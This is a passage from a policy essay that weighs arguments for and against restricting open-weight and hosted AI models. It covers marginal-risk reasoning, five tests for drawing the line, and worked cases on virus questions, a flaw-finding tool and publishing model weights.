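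Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information about biological weapons is already online, and that existing defences, such as controls on dangerous materials, will work just as well against an attacker who has used AI. That is true of DNA screening. But more attacks will get through if AI leads more people to try, and screening will stop a smaller share of them if AI helps attackers plan around it.

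They also make a moral argument: a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe among these beliefs, because there is no record of similar events to base them on and forecasters' figures often differ by a factor of ten or more. This argument would rule out a restriction based only on such an estimate, but not one based on a test that both sides accept.

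The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that a government intervention needs a stronger justification the more it anticipates harm that has not happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The American order of June 2026, which cut off Fable 5, did all three. The paper also cites a Senate bill from after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. The first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime with their instructions.

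That history also bears on free expression. If publishing weights is speech, the American government will find it much harder to require a licence for it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the question is unsettled but that any licensing scheme should include protections for speech. American courts have usually required censors to decide quickly, under clear standards, with prompt review by a judge. Those who want licences could accept such protections without giving up much, unless their scheme depends on keeping its reasons secret.

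### Five places to draw the line

The two sides use five main tests, often in combination. Each test makes its own mistakes.

| What the line depends on | What it lets through | Whom it wrongly stops |
|---|---|---|
| The destructive power of the capability | Fraud and other smaller harms, and cheap specialised tools that nobody tested | Vaccine researchers and others who need dangerous knowledge |
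| The person using it | Trusted insiders, and anyone using a borrowed account | Independent researchers, and people from the wrong country |
| The harmful act | A first attack by someone who does not fear punishment | Almost nobody |
| What the tool adds to existing ones | A series of releases that each add a little | The first developer to reach a capability, even one that mainly helps defenders |
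| Whether anyone can undo the release | Fast misuse of a hosted model | Researchers and small firms who need harmless open models |

Hendrycks and colleagues put most weight on destructive power, as Walter Block does for weapons, but it is hard to measure in advance. Harris suggested treating a model as higher-risk if it meets any one of several criteria, such as having more than 10 billion parameters or costing more than $100,000 to train. Such thresholds are easy to apply but bear little relation to danger. They would cover many models that are useless to a poisoner, and could easily miss a program like MegaSyn, which ran on an old laptop. Testing what a model can do is a better way to judge its danger, but it takes longer.

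The companies' trusted access schemes grant access based on who the user is. Anderljung and Hazell suggest a lighter version, which checks customers against lists of known scammers and possible terrorists and admits everyone else. This burdens far fewer honest users than making everyone prove their good standing, but it misses any attacker who is not yet on a list. The crudest version decides access by nationality, as the June order did.

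Howard draws the line at the harmful act, and Montana's right-to-compute law takes a similar approach by protecting computing for lawful purposes. This approach best respects innocent people but protects least against a crime that leaves no one alive to prosecute it.

The last two tests have supporters on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend asking what a model adds to existing tools because this directs research to the right comparison. A company that wants to withhold a model can use the same test to show that the model is more dangerous. Even defenders of open models accept that nobody can recall one after its release, but the two sides disagree about how much that should count.

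### What a tool adds

Estimating a model's marginal risk requires specifying a harm and a kind of attacker, since a model that adds nothing to what a professional virologist can do may add a lot for a student. The marginal risk is the difference between how often such attackers would succeed with the model and how often they would succeed without it, given existing defences, adjusted for whatever defenders gain from the model.

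Suppose ten people a year try to release a dangerous virus. With textbooks, the internet and existing models, each has a 1 per cent chance of success. A new model raises that to 1.2 per cent. All the successful attackers may have used the model, but it accounts for only the extra 0.2 percentage points, or one additional success every 50 years. If each success would kill a million people, that is still an average of 20,000 extra deaths a year, so a small marginal risk can be too large to ignore. But if the same model also improved the screening of DNA orders enough to cut every attacker's chance by a quarter, to 0.9 per cent, releasing it would save lives.

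How much risk an open model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing it with existing tools and with closed models, and says that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. But a closed model's raw ability is the wrong comparison if its filters would block the attacker, because a somewhat weaker open model could then add a lot of risk simply by answering.

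A comparison on the day of release doesn't settle the matter either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, as an example of how better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get round the safeguards, and how later retraining can weaken those safeguards further. The framework therefore calls for evaluators to repeat the comparison when certain changes occur. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

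Another objection is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If ten releases each raised an attacker's chance of success by a fifth over the one before, a regulator who allowed any increase of less than a quarter would approve them all. Together they would multiply the chance by about 6.2, for example from 1 per cent to more than 6 per cent. Two companies could also publish equally dangerous models on the same day, and each could truthfully say that its release made no difference because of the other's.

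A regulator could avoid this by fixing the starting point. If the limit were a 50 per cent increase over the chance before the first release, the third model would fail, because the chance would by then have risen by 73 per cent. But blocking the third model would leave the first two available, and its developer could complain that they had used up the allowance. Comparing a model with existing tools correctly measures the effect of one more release, but it is a poor way to choose a policy for all releases, because that policy also determines which tools will exist to compare with next year. Much the same problem arises with gun owners in Lester Hunt's distinction between type-risk and token-risk.

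### When the rival model is free

In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese company's open-weight model, came close to the best American models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), this prompted dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, to sign a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), admits that modified versions of open models are hard to trace, but argues that closed models can also fail or be broken into, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

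Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that he had never wanted a ban on open models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and tighter controls on chips and on copying a model by training another on its outputs. Both sides had money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell the chips and computing that open models run on.

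A good free rival such as Kimi K3 weakens the case for any single company's refusals, but it does not show that restriction in general is pointless, since one could equally conclude that the rule has to cover the rival too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this reasoning but warn about its consequences. They argue that a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open models and even ordinary access to hosted ones, and would need stricter controls as training became cheaper. They ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop.

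Amodei proposes controlling the supply of chips and testing models worldwide, which he admits would need China's agreement. He thinks China might agree on biological weapons, since a plague would threaten it too. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues instead that the United States should develop safer open models of its own, so that the world does not depend on Chinese ones. That could help honest users, but an attacker would still choose whichever model had the weakest safeguards.

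The two sides also disagree about who could get around a restriction. Howard notes that a leading model then cost around $100 million to train, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Harris replies, in effect, that hundreds or thousands of criminal and terrorist groups could not. Both are right, because they have different groups in mind. Defenders of restriction worry mostly about sects, which a restriction may stop even if it does nothing to stop governments.

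Much therefore depends on how long a restriction keeps a capability from such groups. Hedlin cites an estimate from the British government's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions gain only a few months, which governments should use to improve defences. That may undervalue the delay, since if every new capability reaches attackers six months late, defenders always have a six-month lead. But the lead helps only if defenders can act within it. Six months is enough to repair a lot of software but probably too little to develop, make and distribute a vaccine, so for biology the same delay mostly postpones the danger.

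### A student's question about viruses

If a student asks a model why only some strains of bird flu spread through the air between mammals, Howard would answer, and so would Narayanan and Kapoor. By Anderljung and Hazell's conditions, a pandemic is certainly harmful enough and hard enough to stop later, but a filter on such questions would block far more students than attackers. Looking for a worrying pattern over many requests would work better. The general answer is in textbooks, so its marginal risk is close to zero. Nearly everyone should agree that a filter that blocks the student is a mistake by the standards of both sides.

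The two sides disagree when a student asks why the virus she is trying to grow keeps dying. Aum Shinrikyo lacked this kind of practical help. Defenders of restriction would want to know who she is and where she works before answering, and would accept that some honest students will not qualify. Advocates of resilience would rely on her laboratory and the companies that sell her materials to notice anything wrong. That is reasonable where somebody checks, but DNA makers are still not required to check.

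### A tool that finds software flaws

The second case is a model that finds security flaws much faster than people can. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have done this for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did, because defenders know their own systems better and can test those systems more thoroughly. By this reasoning, the new model should be widely available. Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict it only if it favoured attackers, which it might where repairs are slow. A large software company can fix a flaw in days, while a hospital may keep using the faulty program for years.

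Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about hospitals, schools and power grids. They concede that restricting access may help in the short run, and regard testing before release as a mild measure that could give defenders time. So both sides can support giving the model first to people who repair important software, and to everyone else later. The two sides disagree about what to do if hospitals are still not ready when the time is up. Anyone who wants to extend the restriction has to explain how it will ever end, but if it is lifted, attackers will reach some hospitals before defenders do.

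### Publishing a powerful model

Finally, a company wants to publish the weights of a model about as good as the best closed ones. Tests show that it is safe enough in cybersecurity. The biology tests are inconclusive, but they suggest that the model might help a beginner grow a dangerous virus.

Harris would not allow the model to be published unless its safeguards were very hard to remove. Anderljung and Hazell would probably keep it on the company's servers, where the company could log requests and block people who misuse it. Howard would publish it. Narayanan and Kapoor lean the same way, since they want governments to promote open models, though cautiously and with a readiness to change course. That readiness helps less than usual here, because a government cannot recall a published model and can only change its policy on later ones.

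Amodei would base the decision on the test, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want better evidence, but they disagree about enforcement. A compulsory test achieves little unless somebody can stop a model that fails it, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to avoid that kind of licensing power. The two sides disagree even more when a test is inconclusive. Amodei fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years, which is a reason to wait for a clear result. The signatories of the July letter want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which would favour publishing despite the uncertainty.

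The disagreement is therefore fairly narrow. It concerns capabilities that might be used to kill a great many people, that defenders could not counter in time, and that nobody has yet shown to be safe or dangerous. One side would keep honest users from these capabilities until there is evidence that they are safe, while the other would not let the government restrict them until there is evidence of harm.

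Both sides also warn of a mistake that nobody can undo. Harris is worried about publishing model weights, while Howard thinks the concentration of power that licensing would bring might also prove permanent. The record so far favors Harris, because the American government eventually relaxed its controls on encryption, but no developer has ever recalled a model that people had downloaded. However, those controls did not give a few companies sole use of a technology as powerful as the one Howard feared, so their relaxation is only limited reassurance that a licensing system that did so could be reversed.
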